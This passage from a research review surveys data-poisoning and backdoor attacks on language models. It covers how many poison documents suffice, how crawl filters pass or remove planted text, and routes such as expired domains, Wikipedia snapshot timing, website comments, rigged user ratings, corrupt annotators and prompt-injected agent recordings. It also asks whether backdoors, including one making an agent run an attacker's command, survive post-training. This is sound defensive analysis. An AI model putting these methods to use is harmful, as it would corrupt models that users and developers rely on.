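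The clean data did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poison examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the successfully backdoored models also took the harmful action without the trigger in more than 2% of tests. Chance played a large part near the threshold, where four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Pallakonda and colleagues studied an attacker who trains and publishes a doctored model, but their results are still useful evidence of how a model learns a backdoor.

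### Why the number could matter more than the share

Souly and colleagues show that the number of poison documents predicts whether the attack succeeds, but they do not establish why. A plausible reason is that the clean data contains almost nothing that contradicts the poison.

The earlier gardener example shows how this could work, if we imagine a model that simply counts pages. Suppose "copper watering can" also appears on 20 ordinary pages in the company's collection of a billion. The phrase then occurs on 220 pages, and snail verse follows it on 200 of them, or 91%. If the company doubles its collection, the phrase appears on 40 ordinary pages, and snail verse still follows it 83% of the time.

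Now suppose she wants to teach the model that snails avoid lettuce, and 10,000 ordinary pages state the opposite. Her 200 pages make up about 2% of the pages on the subject, and if the number of ordinary pages doubles, her share falls to about 1%. On this account, the number of poison documents matters for a rare trigger, while their share matters for a subject that the clean data already covers.

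A direct test of this explanation would add clean documents that contain the trigger, which Souly and colleagues did not do. In their Llama experiment, they increased the clean data a hundredfold, but that data consisted of harmless requests that had little to do with the backdoor. Three other studies from 2026 do fit the explanation, because they looked at effects that ordinary data could counteract and found that the share of poisoned data mattered.

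In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to make models prefer one company or product over a rival, such as one aircraft maker over another. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and poisoned the same share of tokens at every size (0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1%), so the largest model saw about 20 times as much poison as the smallest. Before post-training, the bias was roughly the same at every size, especially at the higher poisoning rates, whereas the larger models should have been much more biased if only the number of poison documents mattered. This could partly be a ceiling effect, because the researchers measured how often a model preferred the attacker's choice, which can't exceed 100%.

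*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer dependence on the share of poison in fine-tuning. The attack tried to make a model fond of a person, country or religion through short answers that never mentioned the target. A dataset with 2,000 poison examples and 3,000 clean ones worked as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000, which has the same 40% share of poison. The paper contrasts this with the result of Souly and colleagues. The *Phantom Transfer* attack has no rare trigger in its basic form, and every clean answer pulls the model back towards its usual style.

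The share also matters when the attacker wants to make the model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned models with clean ones on ordinary text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poisoning rate, and C and a are constants fitted to the data. If a were 2, halving the poisoning rate would cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues proved that a is normally 2 in an idealized training problem where small amounts of poison change the result smoothly. In their real training runs, a was not a whole number, and both constants changed with model size and training time. They used higher poisoning rates than backdoor studies do, so the formula may not hold for a few hundred documents.

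Souly and colleagues also mention that larger models may make up for the extra clean data because they learn from fewer examples. This may contribute to their result, but it can't fully explain it, because quadrupling the data at a fixed model size diluted the poison's effect only slightly.

### Do larger models learn poison faster?

Wan and colleagues got mixed results on model size. When they tried to make the model judge texts as positive, the version with three billion parameters made more than twice as many errors as the one with 770 million. When they tried to make it fail at every task, the largest version, with 11 billion parameters, was the most resistant, losing 25 points on average compared with 36.9 for the 770-million-parameter version.

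In a larger test, described in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were harmful. Depending on the dataset, the harmful examples taught the model to answer dangerous requests, to be hostile to a politician, or to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave a certain year. Another language model scored the responses from 0 to 1, and the researchers measured how much each model's score rose during fine-tuning.

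Larger models generally learned the harmful behavior faster. After five passes over the data, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with an additional rise in measured harmful behavior of about 0.15 for dangerous requests and 0.09 for political hostility. For vulnerable code, the only backdoor of the three, the additional rise was about 0.06, and chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong about 13% of the time. In one family, Google's Gemma-2, larger versions learned less on the first two datasets. Without Gemma-2, the trend for vulnerable code was statistically significant after every pass except the first.

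This is reasonable evidence that size does not protect a model during fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence about web poisoning, because every dataset had the same number of examples, whereas larger models normally get more pretraining data. Bowen and colleagues also note that text planted on the web might result in a poisoning rate orders of magnitude below the lowest they tested.

### Where the figure of 250 may not apply

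Gibberish is an easy payload because almost any random token will do. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested a harder one, in which an agent runs a harmful command on the user's computer. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining data, then turned each model into an agent with clean post-training. They counted a test as a success if the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts.

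With 250 poison documents, the success rate was 0% for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. With 2,500 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the rate was 0.1% for the smallest model and 1.4% for the largest. With 50,000 documents, it was 0.6% for the smallest, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from a single training run, which probably explains much of the irregularity. When the researchers used more poison on the largest model and repeated that run three times, the success rate ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

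These figures are compatible with those of Souly and colleagues, who measured a different payload straight after pretraining. Some of the models may have learned the backdoor and then lost it in post-training. But an attacker who wants a useful payload in a finished agent can't assume that 250 documents will be enough. Bowen and colleagues also found that most of the OpenAI models they fine-tuned did not learn to write vulnerable code when triggered, even when 100 of the 5,000 fine-tuning examples were poisoned.

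The models in the main experiment were also much smaller than today's leading ones, and the researchers trained only the two smallest sizes on more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the finding makes poisoning more plausible, but argues that it doesn't show 250 documents could install a complex data-stealing backdoor in a frontier model. Anthropic likewise says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behavior.

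Finally, all 250 documents have to reach the training data, so a real attacker would have to publish more than that. Graf and colleagues estimate that someone who posted comments on other people's websites would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 into a filtered dataset. Anthropic argues that getting into the training data was always a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents, because anyone who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

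## Can an outsider get poison into a training set?

Most of these researchers added files directly to the training data, which a real attacker usually can't do. In *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, He, Xing and colleagues (2025) call the assumption that attackers can manipulate the data "often unjustified". They reviewed attacks on every stage of a language model's development and found that most assumed some access. They argue that companies keep their data private and clean it thoroughly. The developers of Meta's Llama models, for example, filter out unsafe pages and use both fixed rules and trained models to discard low-quality documents.

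If data cleaning removes everything an outsider plants, it hardly matters that 250 documents can be enough to poison a model. Researchers can measure how much cleaning removes, at least for developers who publish their methods.

### From a web page to a training set

Before one of the gardener's snail pages can enter a model's pretraining data, a crawler has to find it. Many developers rely on Common Crawl, a public archive whose crawler saves copies of web pages in regular batches. Some site owners block crawlers. Some pages also load their text with a script that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl doesn't run scripts, so it saves those pages without the text.

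An extraction program then turns the saved page into plain text and throws away menus, link lists and anything else outside the main content. Next, a language filter removes pages in languages the developer doesn't want. The pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a language model, keeps only pages that a classifier confidently identifies as English or Chinese. It also blocks domains already known to be malicious, but that block would not affect a new gardening site.

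Quality filters remove much more. Simple rules reject pages that are very short, are repetitive or contain too many symbols, and trained classifiers score how closely a page resembles writing the developer considers good. The JoyAI developers also score pages for factual accuracy and safety, and they identify pages that mix several topics, which might catch gardening advice that suddenly turns into verse.

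Removing duplicates is a particular problem for an attacker, who needs the same association to appear many times in the training data. Developers delete exact copies, then look for near-copies by comparing short runs of words. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), developers then compare likely matches token by token and keep the copy from the source they rank higher. For the open model in *Olmo 3* (2025), developers keep the most recently crawled copy and also remove passages that recur across otherwise different pages. If the gardener pasted one poem into 200 pages, this last step could delete it. She would have to vary the poem, which she could do easily with a language model.

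Finally, developers sample from what remains, usually taking more from the sources and topics they value, so a page that passes every filter can still be left out.

The Olmo 3 team started with 252.6 billion crawled documents. Rule-based filters cut these to 38.7 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, about 4% of the original. An outsider's poisoned pages may have a better chance than the average page of getting through, because several developers publish their filters and the outsider can test pages against them.

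### What the filters look for

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested how well such filters remove material designed to interfere with AI crawlers. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who ran the 2024 experiment with a 0.1% poisoning rate.) Some of the material came from Poison Fountain, a web service that generates text and code with deliberate errors. The rest came from Nepenthes and Iocaine, two "tarpits" that trap crawlers in endless generated pages.

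The researchers rebuilt the filters behind three public text datasets (FineWeb, C4 and DCLM) and ran the material through them, along with genuine pages for comparison. The table shows what share survived.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Random pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
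| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain text passed the FineWeb and C4 filters more often than random web pages did, partly because only 28% of the random pages were in English. When the filters removed it, they usually did so under a rule that most words must contain a letter, which removed genuine technical documentation even more often. The filters removed Poison Fountain text because of its format, not because it was wrong.

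The tarpit results also depended on format. The researchers rebuilt the page layout of another tarpit, made by a blogger, and filled it with generated text. FineWeb's filters kept 91.9% of these pages, but only 16.4% when the paragraphs lacked final punctuation.

Code filters were even less of an obstacle. The filters used for the StarCoder2 code models passed 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Human reviewers found errors in 66.5% of a sample of the Poison Fountain code before filtering and in 65.2% of what survived, so filtering barely changed the share. The poison files from the TrojanPuzzle experiments also passed at rates within 3.3 percentage points of their clean originals. However, StarCoder2 is trained on code repositories rather than web pages, so an attacker would first have to upload the code to a repository.

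Scoring pages for factual accuracy, as the JoyAI developers do, could in principle catch such errors. But when Zhang and colleagues asked six language models to find the errors in Poison Fountain's output, the models often disagreed with human reviewers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the reviewers, compared with 0.92 among the reviewers themselves.

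Zhang and colleagues also searched part of the released FineWeb dataset for Nepenthes pages. Common Crawl had saved 36 of them in the two batches they checked, and one was in FineWeb. That rate is close to the 3.0% of saved Nepenthes pages that passed their rebuilt filters. The page in FineWeb is direct evidence that text from an outsider's trap can enter a dataset that developers use for pretraining. But it was one page of aimless text, not 250 documents with a payload, and companies may use stricter filters than the public ones.

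### Buying expired domains

When a dataset consists of links, people may download an image months or years after the maintainers looked at it. If the domain has expired by then, anyone can buy it and serve a different image, and no text filter can fix this.

Carlini and colleagues checked ten such datasets for expired domains and looked up what those domains would cost. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. COYO-700M took nearly a year to build, and by the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

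The attack only affects people who download a dataset after the attacker buys the expired domains. To find out how many do, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests. They looked for computers that requested nearly all of one dataset's images on those domains, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They answered each request with an error message instead of an image.

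Someone who buys domains can change the images on them but not the captions, and so has less control than Carlini and Terzis assumed in 2021. To test whether that matters, the researchers looked for captions that already mentioned the label they wanted and whose images were on domains they could afford. They replaced 1,000 of these images (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP-style model on it. The model gave the targeted photo the chosen label in 60% of tests. The attack worked more than 90% of the time when the aim was to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as unsafe.

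The main defense is for maintainers to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file changes even slightly. A downloader can then discard any image that no longer matches its hash. After the researchers warned them, maintainers added hashes to Conceptual Captions, its larger successor Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash check to the download tool that accounted for about three quarters of the requests they logged.

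Checking hashes discards many harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress them. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who required a match would lose more than 60% of the available images. A check that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can design an image to pass it. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper did not include hashes.

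### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Common Crawl and Wikipedia distribute the text itself, so buying an old domain can't change a copy that a developer already has. An attacker can still get a bad edit into a Wikipedia snapshot by making it shortly before the snapshot program copies the article. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but removing an edit from the site doesn't remove it from a snapshot that already includes it.

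The snapshot program processed articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. From these predictions and records of how quickly editors had undone past vandalism, they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Of the 35 other languages they studied, 22 were easier to poison, with the highest estimate at 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they acknowledge that limits on editing and blocked accounts would keep a real attacker well below these shares. However, an attacker who needs only a few hundred documents would need to poison far less than 6.5% of the articles.

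Wikipedia could copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker can't predict when to edit one. If the copying took 24 hours, about 90% of articles would be protected against a malicious edit that is undone after two and a half hours, as long as the attacker doesn't keep reinstating it. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Editors undo about half of all vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the vandalism left in a snapshot by four-fifths. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues reported adoption only for the image datasets.

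### Public comments

Neither defense works for the web as a whole, where no trusted earlier version exists to compare a page with and no community of editors checks it. Graf and colleagues studied whether an attacker could exploit this by writing comments on other people's websites. Their method, HALFLIFE, splits the journey into stages and multiplies the chances of success at each:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

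To estimate the first term, they looked for comment systems on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found them on 3.4%. For the remaining terms, they replaced real comments in saved copies of pages with short questions and answers, then processed the pages with the public tools behind the Olmo 3 data. The inserted text survived extraction 71.9% of the time. Of the pages where it did, 28.8% passed the general rules, 40.4% of those passed the language filters, and 47.1% of those passed the quality classifier, so about 5.5% passed all three stages (0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471).

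The chance of success on a random crawled page is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%, so 250 surviving documents would take about 190,000 attempts. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments. An attacker who skips such pages needs only 250 / (0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300 successfully posted comments. About 23% of the pages with comment systems had a form that anyone could use without an account. An attacker who used only those forms would need the same number of comments but would have to search more than 800,000 pages to find enough of them.

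An automated program could post this many comments, but an attacker would probably need more. Graf and colleagues posted comments only on their own test sites, because experimenting on real websites could have harmed the owners. They did not measure how many comments a spam filter or moderator would delete. If nine in ten were deleted before the crawler arrived, the attacker would have to post about 63,000. The crawler also has to visit the page after the comment appears, and the attacker doesn't know which pages it will visit.

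Comments are a workable route because websites usually store them as plain text in the page itself, and the filters score the page as a whole, so a short comment has little effect on the score of a long article. The filters passed 5.5% of pages with the inserted text, close to the 7.2% they passed with the original comments. Having GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds to improve their chances did not raise survival significantly. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, since each comment was on a different page. A step that looks for repeated passages, like the one the Olmo 3 team uses, might work better against an attacker who reuses the same wording.

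Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this step separately with GPT-4o-mini and found that it removed some kinds of poison far more often than others. A claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, but strings of random characters survived in 1.2%. When the poison paired a trigger with an answer to a harmful request, the harmful content survived 70% of the time and the trigger 6.7%. Rewriting would therefore destroy most backdoors that rely on an odd string, and the gibberish payload that Souly and colleagues used, but leave many false or biased claims in place.

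### Why advertisements don't work

Graf and colleagues applied the same analysis to buying advertisements, which looks like an easier way to put text on thousands of websites. They examined more than a million advertising slots on about 330,000 pages from Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. 92.9% of the slots were empty, because advertising networks use a script to choose and insert the advertisement after the page opens.

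A developer could use a crawler that runs scripts, so the researchers also opened 10,000 pages with one. Most slots now contained an advertisement, but in 75.9% of all slots the advertisement was in a separate frame, which the extraction program couldn't read. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was all topic suggestions generated by Google and stray bits of code, none of it from advertisers.

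The results for comments weaken the access objection but don't refute it. He and colleagues are right that access needs evidence, as the failure of advertisements shows, but they also accept Wikipedia snapshots as a realistic route. For pretraining, filtering makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out, since the public filters were not designed to detect poison. The objection is stronger for post-training, where an outsider can't just publish a page and wait.

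### Ratings from users

Some developers collect users' ratings of a chatbot's answers and use them in post-training. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that a user can poison a model through these ratings, even though the user can't write the answers. The user asks the model to flip a coin and give a true statement for heads and a false one for tails, then upvotes the answer whenever the false statement comes up. If the developer trains on those ratings, the model learns to prefer the false statement.

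The researchers simulated this with Zephyr, an open model with seven billion parameters. They trained it to treat an invented animal called a wag as real, using 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them poisoned. In multiple-choice tests, the share of single answers endorsing the false description rose from 5% to 51%, and to 65% when the coin-flip prompts also included a question about wags. In a test with financial news, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time before the attack and 73% after training on 100 poisoned ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones. As in the backdoor experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share.

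Multiple-choice tests make the attack look stronger than it is. When the researchers asked "What is a wag?" without offering any options, the model went back to its original answer. It gave the false answer only when they poisoned 5,000 of 10,000 ratings, and then only 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to plant. With the usual 200 poisoned ratings, it appeared in 60% of answers to open-ended programming tasks. With DPO, a different training method that uses pairs of answers, the reported effect on answers about the wag was only 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open-ended ones.

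The attack needs no special access, but it works only if the developer trains on ratings without much checking. Hundreds of upvotes from one account for coin-flip prompts about the same animal would be easy to spot. The attacker could spread the upvotes over many accounts, though Hillel and colleagues did not test whether this would get past a company's safeguards.

### Hired annotators

An attacker could also get hired to compare answers, as He and colleagues suggest. An annotator has more control than an ordinary user because the developer expects to train on the annotator's judgments. The developer usually trains a reward model on these judgments to score answers, then uses the scores to train the assistant.

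In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr studied an annotator who adds a trigger to some prompts and marks the harmful answer as the better one. They measured how often a reward model with seven billion parameters picked the right answer from a pair. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons lowered its accuracy on pairs with the trigger from 73.3% to 42.5%, which is worse than guessing, and poisoning 5% lowered it to 28.2%. Accuracy on other pairs stayed at about 74%, so a routine test would not have revealed the poisoning. A model with 13 billion parameters was about equally vulnerable.

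A corrupted reward model does not always corrupt the assistant. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner and colleagues used poisoned comparisons to make a language model express an opinion about a chosen target. All their attacks failed when the reward model had learned the poison only weakly, and negative opinions were generally harder to plant than positive ones.

A single annotator might supply 0.5% of the comparisons, or one in 200, in a small project but not in one with thousands of workers. Both experiments also began with the false judgments already in the dataset, so they do not show whether an annotator could submit enough of them before the developer noticed, for example by having several people judge the same comparison.

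### Recorded agent sessions

Developers increasingly train agents on recordings of other agents. A capable "teacher" agent browses websites or uses software tools, and the developer fine-tunes a cheaper "student" on the recorded sessions. An attacker who controls a page or tool that the teacher uses can therefore influence the training data without access to the dataset.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested this by hiding instructions in web pages and in the output of a software tool. The instructions told the teacher to send private information to an outside server. When the teacher obeyed, the recording became an example of an agent reading the text and leaking the data. The attack begins as prompt injection and becomes poisoning once the developer trains on the recording.

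In a test with customer-service tools, 200 of the 4,000 recorded examples were poisoned. After fine-tuning, the student leaked data in 100% of tasks where it met the same hidden instructions, up from 17%. In a web-browsing test with 1,242 poisoned examples out of about 54,000, the rate rose from 41% to 91.65%. These rates are for single runs of each task, averaged over two or three rounds. The student also got better at its ordinary tasks, so a developer who checked only performance would have seen no sign of a problem.

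The increases matter more than the final rates because the trigger was the hidden instruction itself, which an unpoisoned agent sometimes obeyed too. The experiment shows that poisoned recordings can make an agent reliably obey an instruction it would otherwise obey only sometimes. It doesn't show that an attacker could plant an innocuous-looking trigger this way, although the researchers did plant such triggers by editing the recordings directly.

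The web recordings had already passed two automated checks, in which other models assigned each session a goal and judged whether the session made sense. Boisvert and colleagues then tried four models designed to detect harmful content. The best one flagged 69.3% of the poisoned web examples and no clean ones, but it missed more than 370 poisoned examples. It is hard to say how well the attack would have worked with those that remained. When the researchers edited recordings directly, 225 poisoned examples were the fewest that had any effect in the web test, and with 454 the attack succeeded 99.1% of the time. In the customer-service test, the strictest detector caught 20.8% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged half of the clean ones.

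Boisvert and colleagues chose how much of the teacher's environment to compromise, and did not estimate how often a real teacher would visit an attacker's page. That frequency depends on how the developer collects the recordings. A teacher that browses the open web could reach almost any site, while one that runs on a private copy of an online shop can load only the pages its developer has installed.

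## Does a planted backdoor survive until the model is released?

To affect users, a backdoor planted through pretraining data must survive the further training that developers do before release. Training on new data tends to weaken what a neural network learned earlier. If this post-training removed backdoors as a side effect, an outsider could successfully poison a model without the backdoor ever reaching users. That would explain the lack of real cases even if filters and detectors caught nothing.

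The 250-document experiment can't test this explanation because Souly and colleagues measured the backdoor at the end of pretraining. They note that they have not shown an attack that survives realistic post-training, though they did run some smaller tests of how clean training affects a backdoor.

### How clean training weakens a backdoor

In one test, the researchers took Pythia models that switched from English to German after a trigger and trained them on at least 1,700 more batches, all of clean text. The attack success rate started near 100% and fell slowly. How fast it fell depended on how the poison had been spread over the earlier batches, but three cases were too few to show a pattern. In another test, the researchers inserted five batches of pure poison near the end of pretraining and then continued with clean batches. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number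 of clean batches, so each additional batch lowered it less than the one before.

Clean training also helped the attacker by making the backdoor harder to discover by accident. Right after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German after a phrase that only resembled the trigger. A little clean training stopped this.

Post-training weakened the backdoor far more. The experiments used German answers as a substitute for harmful behavior, so the researchers imitated safety training by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. After 2,000 such examples, the attack's success rate on Pythia was close to zero. On GPT-3.5-turbo, which had learned the backdoor in fine-tuning, 100 examples were enough to bring the rate below 30%.

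These examples trained the model directly against the payload. A developer who knows nothing about the attack will do the same only if safety training already discourages the payload, as it does with giving dangerous instructions. Post-training does not discourage a payload such as reciting verse about snails.

### Four attacks on a chatbot

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether poison added during pretraining persists in finished chatbots. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to seven billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, with a poisoning rate of 0.1%. They then fine-tuned the models on helpful and safe answers and trained them further on pairs of better and worse answers.

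The researchers wrote the poison documents as conversations between a user and an assistant. A chatbot's training data uses special markers to show who is speaking, and an outsider may not know which markers a developer will choose, so they copied the formats of five other models and avoided the format their own chatbots would use. They tested four attacks, each in separate models.

| Attack | Intended effect | Trigger needed? | Result after post-training |
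|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | The model writes gibberish | Yes | Survived |
| Prompt extraction | The model repeats its input, including any hidden instructions | Yes | Survived |
| Jailbreak | The model answers dangerous requests | Yes | No consistent loss of safety |
| Belief manipulation | The model favors a product or a false fact | No | Survived |

The denial-of-service backdoor worked best. With the trigger in the prompt, up to 100% of individual answers were gibberish, while answers without the trigger looked the same as those of an unpoisoned model. The prompt-extraction results use the best of ten attempts. In models with more than one billion parameters, the backdoor leaked more of the prompt than a handwritten request did in unpoisoned models.

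The evidence for belief manipulation is less direct. The researchers compared the probabilities the chatbot assigned to two prepared answers, for instance that one brand of printer is better than another or the reverse, rather than letting it answer freely. Poisoned models leaned towards the attacker's choice on questions that were not in the poisoned data, but a difference in probability may not change what a user reads.

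The jailbreak failed. A safety classifier found no consistent difference between poisoned and unpoisoned models, although the trigger often made the poisoned models produce incoherent text. Safety training may have removed the harmful part of the payload, since its examples show safe responses to harmful requests. Alternatively, the models may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. They had trained on only about 5% of the text in a full run, and the largest averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained version. The result is therefore poor evidence that safety training would remove a jailbreak from a capable model.

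By contrast, Zhang and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, Hubinger and colleagues found that safety training did not remove backdoors from models they had fine-tuned to misbehave. But they installed those backdoors after pretraining, using a large amount of malicious data, which an outsider who publishes web pages can't do.

Zhang and colleagues then reduced the amount of poison for the denial-of-service attack. The attack worked about as well at a poisoning rate of 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it still clearly survived at 0.001%, or one million tokens. That is a little more than twice the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. So at least one backdoor can survive post-training with an amount of poison that one person could generate with a language model.

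This also casts some doubt on the idea that post-training removes whatever it trains against. Every clean answer in post-training was an example of coherent writing, yet the gibberish backdoor survived. Gibberish may be an unusually durable payload because almost any output counts as success, which also makes it easy to plant.

### An agent that runs the attacker's command

A real attacker would probably want something more useful than gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it on the user's computer. This attack failed or nearly failed with a few hundred or a few thousand poison documents. The main experiment used about 500,000 short documents, or 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus.

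The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then turned each into an agent that works through a command line. Post-training used only clean data and had three stages. The models trained first on more than 140,000 sample answers, nearly half of them about terminal commands, and then on about 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe answers. In the last stage, they attempted 200 terminal tasks and received a reward when a program confirmed that the result was correct.

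The researchers tested two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to get into the agent's input. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. The table shows the attack success rate after all three stages, averaged over three training runs. In the columns for 32 attempts, a test counts as a success if the command appeared at least once.

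| Parameters | Natural trigger, 32 attempts | Natural trigger, one attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts | Rare string, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The poison caused the behavior. Models trained without poison never produced the command, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts when the researchers removed the rare string from the test tasks.

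The backdoor survived post-training, and its success rate was higher after every stage of post-training than after pretraining. With 32 attempts, the natural trigger worked on the largest model 30.2% of the time after pretraining, 92.0% after the sample answers, 91.3% after the answer pairs and 92.7% after the terminal tasks. For the rare string, the figures were 0.4%, 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

A pretrained model has not yet learned to respond in chat format, so testing it could reveal little of what it had learned from the poison. The rise therefore does not mean that clean training strengthened the backdoor, and nobody can tell from these figures how much of the backdoor the first stage removed. The later stages, whose effects are easier to interpret, removed little or nothing.

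The results varied a lot between training runs. For the middle model and the natural trigger, the results of the three runs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% with 32 attempts. An attacker can't repeat a company's training run and keep the best result.

Post-training was also light, using about 6% as much processor time as pretraining for the largest model. A developer who spends a larger share on post-training, especially on reinforcement learning, might remove more of the backdoor. Many developers also train the model on more high-quality text between pretraining and post-training. The paper left this stage out and says its effect on poison is unknown.

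### One attempt or thirty-two

The paper argues that 32 attempts is a fair measure because an agent in use will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But the tests repeated the same request 32 times, whereas real users make different requests. This difference matters for the rare string. If each attempt had an independent 1.8% chance of producing the command, the command would appear at least once in 32 attempts about 44% of the time (1 − 0.982³²). The measured rate was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated on a minority of requests. The command appeared in roughly one in six attempts at those requests and in none of the attempts at the other 90%.

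An attacker who targets a single request will therefore usually fail, however often the agent retries it, while an attacker who reaches 32 different requests has a chance of success closer to 44%. This difference matters less for the natural trigger, because the largest model ran the command in about half of all single attempts.

With less poison, the backdoor rarely worked on a single attempt. In the run with 2,500 documents, the largest model produced the command in 0.07% of attempts, or about one in 1,400. In the run with 50,000 documents, the rate was 0.04%. Such a backdoor has survived, but it would be useful only to an attacker who could show the trigger to agents thousands of times.

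### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

The poison documents behind all these figures stated a false rule. They looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a software update, and presented the attacker's command as the normal step for a certain kind of path. The gardener could do the same by publishing articles, forum answers and manuals which mention in passing that the proper response to a copper watering can is a poem about snails.

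The researchers compared this with the 2024 study's method, which demonstrates the behavior in invented conversations. They wrote the conversations in 32 chat formats, none of which the finished agent used. At the same poisoning rate, this method rarely worked. With 32 attempts, the largest model produced the command in 3.2% of tests with the natural trigger and 0.0% with the rare string. With one attempt, the natural trigger worked 0.1% of the time.

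The paper suggests that a demonstration teaches the model a pattern of response, which clean conversations later overwrite. The model learns a stated rule more like a fact about the world. Clean post-training teaches the agent how to use a terminal but does not contradict this false fact, so the agent can still act on it in a format that was not in the poisoned data.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it on its own. The stated rules came in 50 document styles and the demonstrations in 20, so the greater variety may account for part of the difference. Demonstrations can also survive when the payload is simple, as they did in the gibberish attack.

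The finding is partly bad news for developers, because a filter could find and discard chat transcripts in web text, but a false sentence in a technical note has no unusual format to detect.

### What 0.1% amounts to

Every model in the main experiment trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same poisoning rate, so the poisoned share was always 0.1% and the number of poisoned documents was always 500,000. The results therefore can't show whether the share or the number mattered. A few extra runs trained smaller models on smaller datasets, but model size changed along with dataset size, and each configuration was trained only once.

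The difference is very large for an attack on a larger dataset. The table shows how many poison documents an attacker would need at two of the study's poisoning rates, 0.1% and 0.0005%, in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, which is a more realistic size for a large commercial model. It uses the study's average of about 200 tokens per poison document.

| Poisoning rate | Size of corpus | Poison tokens | Poison documents |
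|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 billion | 100 million | 500,000 |
| 0.1% | 15 trillion | 15 billion | 75 million |
| 0.0005% | 100 billion | 500,000 | 2,500 |
| 0.0005% | 15 trillion | 75 million | 375,000 |

If the number of poisoned documents matters, as it did for gibberish, an attacker could repeat the main result with 500,000 documents, or 0.00067% of the larger corpus. If their share of the corpus matters instead, the attacker would need 75 million. At the survival rates Graf and colleagues measured for website comments, about one in 25 reaches a filtered dataset, so the attacker would have to post about 12.5 million comments in the first case and 1.9 billion in the second. Posting 12.5 million would take a very large spam campaign, and almost no one could post 1.9 billion.

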